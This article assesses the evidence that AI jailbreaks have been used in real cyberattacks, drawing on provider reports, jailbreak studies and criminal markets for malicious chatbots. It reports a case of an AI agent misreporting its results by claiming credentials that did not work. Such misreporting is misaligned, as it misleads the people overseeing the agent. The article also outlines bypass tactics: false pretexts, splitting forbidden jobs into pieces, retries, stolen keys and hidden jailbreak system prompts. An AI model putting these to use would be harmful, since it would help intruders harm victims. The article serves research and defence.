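# Have AI jailbreaks been used in real cyberattacks? How to judge the evidence from published demonstrations, prompt sales and recorded intrusions

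## What counts as using a jailbreak in an attack

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting an artificial intelligence (AI) model so that it does something its provider trained it to refuse or set up other systems to block. Some people publish jailbreaks on the open web, and others advertise them on criminal forums. AI companies have also reported break-ins at real organisations by attackers who had jailbroken or deceived a model. An early case was the espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in June 2026 a report of one jailbreak led the United States to impose export controls on the company's Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic then withdrew the model from all users for almost three weeks.

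"Hackers used a jailbreak" can describe a boast on a forum or a ransom demand sent to a hospital. To tell which, a reader needs to know what the model did, what safeguards were in place, and who observed it.

### Models, agents and safeguards

A chat model answers a typed request, called a prompt, with text. The text does nothing by itself. An attacker who gets a malicious script from a chat model still has to repair it, deliver it and run it.

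An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can carry out many steps by itself. The model writes a command, the software around it runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Attackers use models both in conversation and as agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes some attackers who had Claude help in conversation with malware and phishing kits (phishing is tricking people into handing over passwords or opening a malicious file). Others had it run commands inside victims' networks while a human picked each target, and a few left groups of agents working on several victims for hours or days. More autonomy did not always mean more harm, since a human directed every step in several of the worst compromises.

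Safeguards are the measures a provider uses against misuse before, during and after a conversation. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further on example answers and human ratings, and most refusals come from this further training. During a conversation, smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers and block those that they flag as dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin for error. Providers also monitor past use for suspicious patterns and can ban accounts as a result. One Anthropic study drew on 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated checks and human investigators identified them.

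The claim that a jailbreak worked is incomplete unless it specifies which safeguards the prompt got past. A prompt may get past the model's safety training but be blocked by a classifier, or it may get past both and the provider may still ban the attacker's account a week later.

Definitions differ on whether a failed attempt is a jailbreak, which affects how many get counted. The US standards agency NIST (2025) includes failed attempts, defining a jailbreak as a prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Anthropic uses the word only for techniques that do bypass the safeguards. People also disagree about particular cases. When a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its launch, Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Many jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour,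 while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden tasks.

A jailbreak can look like an ordinary request. Often it is a pretext, a false story told to the model, such as a claim that the work is an authorised security test. A pretext counts as a jailbreak if the model would have refused the same request without the story. Pretexts are hard to stop because honest and criminal requests can be worded identically. In a July 2026 post on Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic includes penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points) among the tasks where legitimate and harmful uses differ only in who is doing the work and on whose authority. The model can't confirm either from the prompt.

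### Four things people confuse with a jailbreak

**Prompt injection** hijacks a model that someone else is using. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose AI system scores job applications. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the system to approve it, and the model treats the line as an instruction. The candidate never had access to the recruiter's system. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the model's own user and gets it to break the provider's rules.

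Prompt injection can be serious in its own right. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system and got it to hand over the vendor's access keys. This was an intrusion through a model in the vendor's own system, not a jailbreak in the sense used here. Reports often confuse the two, partly because the terminology is unsettled. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, calls jailbreaks a form of prompt injection, while the programmer Simon Willison objected when an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy did the same. When a report uses either term, it helps to check whose model was manipulated.

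**A model altered to have no refusals** can be used without a jailbreak. When a developer publishes a model's parameters (an open-weight model), anyone with the skill and hardware can retrain it until it stops refusing, then run it without a provider monitoring its use. But Cisco Talos points out that larger models, which generally give better results, need more computing power than many users have at home.

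**A stolen account** gives an attacker access to a model, but unless the account has special permissions, the model will still refuse whatever it would refuse the owner. Programs identify themselves to an AI service with an API key, a string of characters tied to a paying customer. A thief who copies the key can resell it, or use it to run an attack at the customer's expense and under the customer's name. Anthropic reports that one political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Using a stolen key does weaken one safeguard, because a ban falls on the customer instead of the thief.

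An attacker may not need a jailbreak if the request looks harmless. The Anthropic post lists debugging, network administration and questions about old software flaws among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers should let through. An attacker who wants a script debugged can ask directly and get the same answer as a student.

The line between a jailbreak and ordinary use is blurry because an attacker can split a forbidden job into requests that each look routine, as the operators in Anthropic's espionage case did. The useful test is whether the model would have done the whole job if asked plainly. If it would have refused but did the job in pieces, the attacker got past a safeguard. The attacker bypassed no safeguard if the provider allows anyone to make each request and the attacker already had the plan. Published accounts seldom include the plain request, so outsiders often cannot run this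 test.

### The stages of an intrusion

Security teams describe break-ins using a shared vocabulary from ATT&CK, a catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. During reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information to plan the attack, such as which of an organisation's servers can be reached from the internet and what software they run. Entry means getting into the network, perhaps with a stolen password or through an unpatched flaw.

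Attackers rarely want the first machine they break into, so they move through the network, often passing through several systems and accounts. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, notes that intruders who use legitimate credentials and the network's own tools may be harder to spot. Theft means copying data out of the network, and extortion means demanding money under threat of publishing or selling that data. Not every attack includes all these stages or follows this order, and F5's *What Is MITRE ATT&CK®?* gives the same caution about the ATT&CK catalogue.

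Anthropic links several break-ins to suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that programmers had left in the code. In another case, the attackers started with one stolen developer credential and gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, then posted it on a public website to press for a ransom.

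A model may help greatly at one stage of an attack and hardly at all at the next, so a claim that an attack used AI is too vague to assess unless it names the stage. "AI-assisted attack" could mean that an agent moved through a network for two days or that a chat model corrected the grammar in a phishing email.

### Six levels of evidence

Several separate events lie between a published jailbreak and a harmed victim, and each needs its own proof.

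| Level | What happened | Record that would establish it | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone publishes a jailbreak | The text, plus a repeat of the result on the named version of the model | Anyone who can test it |
| 2 | Someone offers it for sale | The advert or forum post; a test purchase shows whether there is a product | Forum users, and security firms that watch forums |
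| 3 | An attacker tries it on a model | The prompt, tied to an attacker's account or machine | The provider; the attacker |
| 4 | The model complies | The model's answer, or the commands it issued as an agent | The provider; the attacker |
| 5 | The attacker uses the output against a victim | Traces on the victim's systems that match the output | The victim and its investigators |
| 6 | Harm follows that the attacker could not otherwise have caused | A comparison with what other available tools could have done | No one party; providers and outside testers can attempt it |

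From level 3 upwards, each event builds on the one before. Publication and sale are somewhat separate, because an attacker can write a jailbreak without having read or bought one. Good proof of an attack at level 5 therefore doesn't show whether published prompts are dangerous. With agents, levels 4 and 5 can happen within the same second, because the software runs a command as soon as the model has written it.

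Level 6 is about uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with the model beyond what other available tools already allow. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes uplift as the extra harm with AI compared with no AI. For grading jailbreaks, Anthropic proposes a stricter comparison, which counts other, weaker AI models among the tools an attacker already has. Level 6 should use the stricter comparison, because a criminal who fails to jailbreak one model can try others instead of working without AI.

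### Who holds the records

Providers have the best evidence for levels 3 and 4, because prompts and answers pass through their systems. But they choose what to publish, and Anthropic says its case studies are the most notable ones it found, not typical misuse. Providers also see less of what happens outside the model. When an agent runs the commands, the logs will include results from the victim's machines, but the agent's own summary of its success is weak evidence. Anthropic found that in the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes reported obtaining credentials that did not work.

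Attackers sometimes leave their own records exposed. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a directory that the security firm Malbear Labs found during a routine sweep of the internet. It held more than 70 transcripts of an agent's sessions and a jailbreak prompt of about 78,000 characters. Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts. These records are strong evidence for levels 3 and 4, and they did not depend on the provider.

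The same find is good but incomplete evidence for level 5. The transcripts showed the agent breaking into the telecom company and extracting credentials, and the agent's reports listed billing data and access to what Malbear described as millions of patient records. Mascellino notes that Malbear did not say in its post whether the firm checked any of this with a victim, or whether all 13 other organisations under attack were breached. Transcripts without refusals also don't prove that the jailbreak mattered, because the model might have complied without it.

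The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) covers an intrusion at an internet provider that Microsoft linked to a tool called CyberStrikeAI. The attacker reached subscriber records and, within 13 minutes, planted web shells (small scripts that let an outsider send commands to a server) on three machines. Evidence like this from victims establishes damage, but it doesn't show what anyone typed to a model or whether the model refused at first. The exception is malware that itself calls an AI model, since investigators may recover the prompts from its code.

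Few published cases show both a jailbreak and its use in an attack. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, listed 289 reported attacks by 17 November 2026 and graded 146 of them "confirmed", on evidence such as provider logs, recovered prompts or forensic detail. A "confirmed" grade means that the attacker used AI, with or without a jailbreak. Only 119 of the 289 entries name the model, and without the name nobody can tell which safeguards the attacker faced.

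Forum posts are the easiest records to find, but they are the weakest evidence. Cisco Talos tried to get access to FraudGPT, a criminal chatbot advertised as able to produce undetectable malware, among many other things. After long negotiations, the seller gave Talos a username and password that did not work, then asked for cryptocurrency in exchange for a way around the login page. Talos concluded that there was no working product, and other would-be buyers described the same scam.

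Suppose a seller offers a jailbreak for a popular chat model and boasts that it will write malware for hospital networks. A security firm sees the advert and blogs that criminals "now have" such a tool, though nobody at the firm has bought it. A reporter changes "have" to "are using", and an editor turns the hospitals into victims with the headline "Hackers turn jailbroken AI on hospitals". Most readers will take this as level 5, an attack on a real victim, but the evidence is still level 2, an offer for sale. The advert supports only a headline like "Seller claims AI jailbreak can help attack hospitals". To support the published one, the reporter would need a hospital with traces of a break-in, and a log or recovered file connecting those traces to the jailbroken model.

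## What a published demonstration proves

A published demonstration is better evidence than a seller's advert, because outsiders can often repeat it. It shows that a particular model, on a particular date, produced something its safeguards should have stopped. Some demonstrations consist of a single result, such as a piece of malware, which is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail. Others report a success rate over many requests. That rate depends heavily on how the researchers counted, so it may prove less than it seems to.

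### How researchers count successes

Researchers usually start with a list of requests that a model ought to refuse. They apply the jailbreak to each request, send the result to the model, and have a judge decide whether the answer counts as a success. The judge can be a person, a simple program or another AI model. The share of successes is called the attack success rate.

An attack success rate is normally the share of requests that succeed, not the share of attempts, as the Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If a model refuses a request 49 times and complies on the fiftieth try, many studies record a success. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine an earlier comparison of two methods on a Llama 2 model, in which one scored 89% and the other 31%. The first method drew 392 answers to every request and kept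 the most promising one, while the second drew a single answer. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98).

The Microsoft researchers then put 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness setting turned up high. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Real attackers can also keep trying, so a success rate over 50 tries is still useful evidence. But without knowing the number of tries, a reader can't tell whether a high rate came from the jailbreak or from repeated attempts.

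Some test lists also include requests that no provider forbids. The 160 requests came from that earlier study, which presented each one as a breach of providers' policies. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activity against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that the policy plainly allowed. Another request asked how adult websites charge their subscribers. A model that answers it has not been jailbroken, but the answer still raises the success rate.

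A demonstration's result also depends on how the answers are judged. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), early studies often used a program that only checked whether an answer opened with a stock refusal phrase. Any other answer counted as a successful jailbreak, even if it was rambling or useless. Many later studies use an AI model as the judge, sometimes with a detailed marking scheme, but these judges can disagree widely. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) compared the verdicts of two AI judges with hand labels for 500 answers from a small open-weight model. Only 14% of the answers that one judge flagged as jailbroken contained the harmful content requested, compared with 79% for the other. However, the more precise judge caught only 30% of the harmful answers that at least one of the two had flagged.

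False alarms inflate the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues express the measured rate as the true success rate times the share of successes that the judge catches, plus the true failure rate times the share of failures that it wrongly flags. If a jailbreak really works on 2% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of successes but also flags 5% of failures, the measured rate will be about 6.7% (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98), more than three times the true rate.

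A judge can also count an answer as a successful jailbreak when it sounds harmful but doesn't address the request. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) attributes systematic overestimates of success to elaborate jailbreaks, which add so much noise that the answer often drifts from the original request. Someone who puts a request for working ransomware inside a long story may get a menacing scene about a hacker but no usable code.

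### The first large study of public prompts

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the jailbreaks that people share online. The models it tested are long out of date, so its success rates don't apply to current ones, but few later studies have tracked public prompts through a provider's updates in the same way.

The team collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. The researchers identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly from the labels that users had given them. They then grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording into 131 "communities", most of them small. A community in this study is a set of near-copies of the same text, not a group of people. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, nearly four in five of which had posted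 only one. The researchers took this as a sign that amateurs did most of the sharing.

For the main test, the team took five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters and combined them with 390 forbidden questions on 13 topics, asking each question five times. They tested six models on the resulting 107,250 samples. An answer had to do more than avoid refusing to count as a success. For a question about how to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), an answer that explained what botnets are without giving steps counted as a failure.

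On GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, the average success rate was 69% with a jailbreak and 41% without one. The second figure is high because the model readily answered questions on some of the "forbidden" topics. It answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying without a jailbreak, and jailbreaks lowered that figure to 90%. The malware questions are more useful for judging attacks. Jailbreaks raised the success rate on those from 9% to 64%, and the best prompt got an answer every time. On GPT-4, the rate rose from 7% to 57%. These figures count specific answers to questions about malware, which are easier to produce than code that runs.

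The researchers repeated the test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5 to see how long the prompts kept working. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. Requests without a jailbreak succeeded about as often as before, so OpenAI seemed to have targeted the jailbreaks and not the topics. The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the request came with an old jailbreak. But small changes of wording brought the best prompt's success rate back up from 48% to as much as 86%, and three prompts from the less popular clusters still worked more than 80% of the time without any rewording.

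Shen and colleagues also report that the earliest of their five most effective prompts had been online for more than 240 days. This doesn't mean the prompt worked for all that time, because a prompt can stay on a website long after the provider has blocked it. A blocked prompt may also need only light editing to work again.

### What the 97% figure measured

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used AI models as the attackers in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, published in *Nature Communications*. They instructed four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to talk nine other models into fulfilling 70 harmful requests. Each conversation ran for ten turns, and the much-quoted overall success rate was 97.14%.

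The 97% figure means that 68 of the 70 requests got an answer with the highest harm score from at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Results for single targets varied widely. DeepSeek-V3 gave such an answer to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61%, and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86%, or two of the 70. Results also depended on the attacker. DeepSeek-R1 reached the top score on 90% of requests with at least one target, while Qwen3 235B managed 13%, largely because it kept revealing its own tactics. The claim that "AI can jailbreak AI 97% of the time" is therefore wrong for every model in the study.

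The controls are better than in many jailbreak studies. When the researchers put the 70 requests to the targets directly, the answers were rarely harmful, which is good evidence that the persuasion made the difference. The researchers also tested a simple defence on ten of the requests by adding a fixed safety instruction to every message to the target. Only five of 900 messages then received a top-scoring answer. The high rates therefore apply to models without even this simple defence, and a provider's full set of safeguards could change them again.

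Answers got the top score if their instructions were detailed enough for a layperson to follow. Three AI models scored the answers, and their average closely matched the researchers' own scores on a sample of 100. But Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that they could not confirm that everything in the answers was accurate, and they did not run all of the harmful code. They also withheld their instructions to the attackers and the list of requests, but offered both to researchers who ask. That is a sensible precaution, though it makes the result harder for outsiders to check.

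### The password stealer

One well-known demonstration included running the code. In March 2025 the network security company Cato Networks announced that one of its researchers, Vitaly Simonovich, had persuaded four AI tools to write an infostealer, a program that steals saved information, for Google's Chrome browser. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researcher Proves GenAI Tools Can Develop Google Chrome Infostealers* names the tools as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT-4o. Simonovich presented the task as part of a detailed fictional story. He had set up a test copy of Chrome with fake passwords for the program to steal.

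Cato Networks' *The Rise of the Zero-Knowledge Threat Actor* (2025) describes Simonovich as having "no prior malware coding experience". HotHardware's *Researcher Alarmingly Tricks DeepSeek And Other AIs Into Building Malware* reported this as "no prior coding experience", a much bigger claim. Simonovich was a threat intelligence researcher, so he presumably knew what an infostealer has to do and could recognise progress. Somebody who had never programmed might not know what to ask for next when the first version crashed.

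HotHardware also reports that the programs worked against Chrome 133, then nearly the latest version, and that Simonovich never told the models how to extract or decrypt the passwords. If so, the models supplied real technical knowledge, and the demonstration is stronger evidence than a chat transcript that an AI judge has marked as harmful.

The demonstration is still some way from an attack. The program ran on a machine that Simonovich controlled, and in its announcement Cato mentions no test of getting it onto someone else's machine, evading security software or collecting the passwords afterwards. None of the affected companies publicly confirmed the result. Microsoft and OpenAI acknowledged Cato's message but did not respond further, DeepSeek did not reply, and Google declined an offer to see the code. Cato sells security services, which is a reason to read phrases like "zero-knowledge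 threat actor" with some care, though not a reason to disbelieve the test.

### Are jailbroken answers any good?

Running a password stealer on a test machine is fairly easy, but many other harmful answers are hard to check, because nobody wants to build the bomb to find out whether the instructions work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by using harmless questions with known answers, mostly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They trained or instructed models to refuse these questions, jailbroke them, and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy that the model loses:

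tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

The second accuracy figure covers only the questions the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't affect it. If a model normally gets 90% right but only 45% when jailbroken, the tax is 50%.

The eight jailbreaks in the study differed greatly in how much they reduced the model's accuracy. Some had almost no effect, while one that had a second AI model repeatedly rewrite the request cut accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92%. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much accuracy fell. The team also reworded mathematics problems to mention bombs or drugs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's ordinary safety training made it refuse most of them. Two jailbreaks then got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. In one published example, about a drug smuggler's earnings, a jailbroken model explained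 its reasoning in detail but arrived at 7 kilograms when the right answer was 20. A judge that checks only for compliance would have scored this answer as a complete success.

More recent work suggests that jailbreaks now reduce a model's abilities less than they used to. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible. One automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. The same attack got past Anthropic's biology classifier between 92% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

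The earlier study by Nikolić and colleagues found no such benefit from larger models. The two teams used different kinds of jailbreak, which may explain part of the disagreement. In the earlier study, the jailbreaks that reduced capability most had an AI model rewrite the request, which can garble it, whereas the Anthropic team used fixed templates. Stronger models were also better at decoding requests that a jailbreak had put into cipher. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable, and this advice is more urgent with the newer models of late 2026.

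It is less clear how this applies to break-ins. All five tests used multiple-choice biology questions, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. Performance fell more on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a biology task for agents, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals fell by 40% on average under a subset of the jailbreaks. An intrusion by an agent probably resembles that task more than a multiple-choice exam, but this was one small experiment, so 40% is not a reliable estimate of how much jailbreaks reduce a model's hacking ability.

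### What an attack needs besides a compliant answer

Demonstrations seldom test four things that an attacker depends on:

- The output has to be correct, and correct for the victim's systems, which may differ from the researcher's test machine. Attackers can often spot a mistake by running the code and asking for a repair, so errors may slow them down without stopping them.
- The model has to keep complying over a long session. Most demonstrations test one request or a short conversation, and a result from chat may not hold for an agent. The difference can favour the attacker. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-4o had a success rate of 12% on harmful requests in chat and 74% when it controlled a web browser, with no jailbreak in the second case.
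- The jailbreak has to survive updates. As the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 showed, a provider can disable most public prompts at once and without announcing it. The date of a test therefore matters as much as the name of the model.
- The account has to stay open. A researcher may need only one answer, while an intruder may need the model for days. Some demonstrations come from bug bounty programmes, in which a company pays outsiders to find holes, and a success there does not show how quickly the company would have banned a criminal.

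### Twenty steps in a row

A high success rate on single requests can mislead in either direction. Suppose an intrusion takes 20 steps, and the jailbroken model complies with each step 95% of the time. The chance that it complies with all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so a jailbreak that looks almost perfect in a demonstration would usually fail to finish this job.

If the attacker can retry each refused step once, the model has to refuse twice in a row to block a step, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the probability that all 20 succeed is 0.9975²⁰, or about 95%, compared with about 36% without retries.

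Both results assume independence: the chance of compliance is 95% at every step and on every retry, whatever happened before. But Chouldechova and colleagues found that the odds of success vary a great deal from one request to another. If the model always complies with 19 of the steps and always refuses the last, the average is still 95%, but the attacker can't finish by repeating the request. They would have to reword it, split it up or do that step by some other means. Assuming independence can also underestimate the attacker's success. If a jailbreak works for a whole session 95% of the time and otherwise fails at the start, the attacker completes all 20 steps in 95% of sessions without retries.

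Monitoring makes retries risky, because every refusal can draw the provider's attention. Suppose the attacker has only one account, and each refusal carries a 50% chance that the provider suspends it before the attacker can retry. Each step then succeeds about 97.4% of the time (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95), and the chance of completing all 20 steps falls from 95% to about 59%. If every refusal led to an immediate suspension, the attacker could never retry, and the chance would return to 36%.

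Speed matters here as much as accuracy. A ban a week later would have been too late to stop the attackers who took over a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An attacker with a supply of stolen API keys can also switch to another customer's account and continue, unless the provider links the two accounts.

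## How jailbreaks are sold and whether buyers get what they pay for

An attacker who can't write a working jailbreak, or doesn't want to keep repairing one after every model update, can try to buy one. Researchers have bought and tested some of these products. Some of the products produced usable malicious code, though several of those were mainstream models sold under another name. In other cases, the sellers took the money and sent nothing.

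### What sellers offer

The simplest product is a single prompt, which the buyer pastes into an ordinary chat model. Any buyer can copy it and post it for free the next day, and it loses its value once the model's provider blocks it.

A wrapper service spares buyers from having to paste in a jailbreak themselves. Developers who build on an AI model can write a standing instruction, called a system prompt, that the model receives with every user message. A bank might use one to keep its chatbot on the subject of banking. The seller of a wrapper service puts a jailbreak in the system prompt and gives customers a chat window with a sinister brand name. When a customer types a request, the seller's software sends it to the model's provider with the hidden prompt, then shows the customer the answer. Security researchers call this jailbreak-as-a-service. The provider can shut down the whole business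 by closing the seller's accounts.

Other sellers rent out open-weight models that have been altered to no longer refuse requests. No provider can switch these services off, but the models are usually weaker. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Ciancaglini and Sancho judge that none of the free altered models is as powerful as a commercial model such as Google's Gemini. Sellers promise a chatbot that never refuses when they advertise either altered models or jailbreaks, though renting out an altered model is not selling a jailbreak. Some sellers also deal in stolen accounts and API keys.

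### Adverts, prices and free samples

Sellers post on criminal forums, on marketplaces on the anonymity network Tor, and on Telegram, where a bot (an automated account) can be the shop or the product. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* reports that the security company Bitsight also saw jailbreak activity in private messages and on public code-sharing sites between July 2025 and July 2026. Some sellers make little effort to hide. *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, by Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, describes a service whose developer ran an official website and a YouTube channel with tutorials, and answered customers by email.

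*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found that a typical listing ran to about 217 words and included a price, a list of functions, contact details and screenshots of the chatbot answering criminal requests. Cisco Talos copied a list of 25 features from FraudGPT's website, including page hosting and virtual machines, which no language model provides by itself. When Talos tried to get access, it found that there was no working product.

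Some sellers give a free copy, which forum users call a voucher copy, to someone who will then vouch for the product. Three of the 14 services in the study by Lin and colleagues did so. KELA's *2025 AI Threat Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot called EvilAI that cost between $10 and $60, depending on the features, but was free to anyone who promoted it on their own channel. Praise on a forum is hard to trust when the person giving it may have received the product in exchange. One seller put a demonstration version on a legitimate chatbot platform, where it stayed up from at least July 2023 to March 2024 in breach of the platform's rules.

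### The Malla study

The study by Lin and colleagues, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, is still the fullest measurement of this market. "Malla" is the team's abbreviation for a malicious application built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The data are from 2023 and the models are long out of date, so the results are best read as a history of how the market began.

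The researchers searched nine underground marketplaces and forums with 145 keywords related to language models. They collected 13,353 listings from 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT launched, to 12 October 2023. They used GPT-4 to make a first selection, then checked the text and images by hand. Only 25 listings offered a malicious AI service. These advertised 14 services from 11 sellers, one of whom had posted 11 of the 25.

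The team also found 198 free chatbots on two public platforms where anyone can build a chatbot on top of an existing model. The team counted a chatbot if at least one of three tries at a malicious request gave a usable result, such as code that compiled or a readable phishing email. The abstract's total of 212 "real-world Mallas" includes these chatbots and the 14 services, so 93% of the total were free.

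Most of the 14 services charged a monthly subscription, between $65 and $199. Others sold access outright, for as little as $10, or charged by the message, at $0.78 for 50 messages. Lin and colleagues point out that a month of the most expensive subscription cost half as much as a conventional computer worm on sale for $399. This comparison makes the chatbots look like better value than they are, because two months of that subscription cost $398 and the worm is a finished program.

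#### Three payments for nothing

The researchers tried to obtain the services, with approval from their university's ethics board. They got nine of the 14, paying for seven and getting free copies of two. The sellers of another three (WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT) promised on their websites to email access automatically once a cryptocurrency payment arrived, but the team paid and received nothing. The seller of DarkBERT broke off the conversation when the researchers asked what the product could do.

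Three of the ten services the team paid for never arrived. Ten purchases are too few to estimate how common fraud is, and a seller who suspects that a buyer is a researcher has a reason not to deliver. But other WormGPT customers also complained that they had paid and received nothing, and forum users reported FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD as scams.

#### Finding the model and the hidden prompt

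Sellers rarely say which model their service uses. The researchers identified it from the source code for two of the nine services. For others, they examined the traffic between the website and their own computer. EscapeGPT's traffic contained one label naming GPT-3.5 and another naming a jailbreak. To identify or confirm three of the models, they collected 15,114 answers from six candidate models and trained a program to recognise which model had written a given answer. When the program named a model, it was right about 87% of the time.

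Three of the nine services used GPT-3.5, and another two relied on jailbreak prompts. The other four ran on models the researchers classed as uncensored. One was an altered version of Llama 2, and the rest were older OpenAI models that answered malicious requests with little resistance. The source code of Evil-GPT and WolfGPT contained no jailbreak. An advert for an "unrestricted" AI therefore doesn't prove that the seller has a jailbreak, even when the product works.

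The free chatbots were easier to examine, because 143 of the 198 displayed their prompts openly. The researchers used prompt injection to extract the jailbreak prompts from the other 55, sending each chatbot a message designed to make it repeat the text at the start of its instructions. This produced 52 prompts, covering 54 of the 55 chatbots.

A chatbot might invent a prompt when asked for one, so the team tested the method on the 143 chatbots whose prompts they already knew. It worked 93% of the time, and the recovered text closely matched the original. Three prompts from the paid services brought the collection to 182 jailbreaks. EscapeGPT's hidden prompt resembled one already on a public website, and the paid services' output was often very similar to that of free public jailbreaks.

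#### How well the products worked

The researchers tested the nine services with 31 requests, sending each request three times. They took the requests from screenshots in the sellers' adverts, which should have favoured the sellers. The table shows how often a request for malicious code produced code that compiled, meaning the computer accepted it as a valid program.

| Service | Price in 2023 | What was behind it | Code requests answered with code that compiled |
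|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | 67% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Older OpenAI model | 65% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Older OpenAI model | 57% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Older OpenAI model | 52% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 29% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Altered Llama 2 | 21% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 11% |
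| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | 5% |

Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did worse than Evil-GPT, which cost a one-time fee of $10. Three of the four best services used a model that needed no jailbreak.

Antivirus scanners flagged very little of the code that compiled. The team had two security professionals inspect 30 unflagged samples, and 26 did something malicious, such as stealing browser cookies or deleting files. The other four were harmless, so the scanners were right not to flag them.

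In a harder test, the researchers installed a vulnerable version of a call-centre program and asked for exploits, programs that take advantage of a specific flaw, for two known flaws in it. The nine services produced 50 attempts, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Many of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw or fetched the web page about it. Seven of the exploits written for these two flaws and a third flaw did work against a deliberately insecure training program, so the models could produce the general type of attack but couldn't fit it to a real target.

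The AI-written phishing emails were also less convincing than ordinary ones. Eighty-three volunteers recruited online judged a mixture of emails without seeing the senders' addresses. They recognised 78% of the AI-written phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. They also suspected more than a third of the genuine emails, so they were wary throughout. The AI emails were recognisable because most made urgent demands for account details or money.

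Finally, the team looked for the products' output in real attacks. None of the malicious code from their tests was already in VirusTotal, a large database of suspicious files, and none of 71 real phishing emails or 36,343 phishing pages closely resembled the AI versions. This is weak evidence that criminals weren't using the services, because a model's output varies each time and the code comparison could only find exact copies.

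### WormGPT and the products that took its name

WormGPT, on sale by July 2023, made this market famous. Its seller advertised it as a criminal alternative to ChatGPT and said it was built on a customised version of GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. If the claim about GPT-J was true, the original WormGPT involved no jailbreak. Lin and colleagues couldn't check, because WormGPT was one of the services that took their payment without providing the service.

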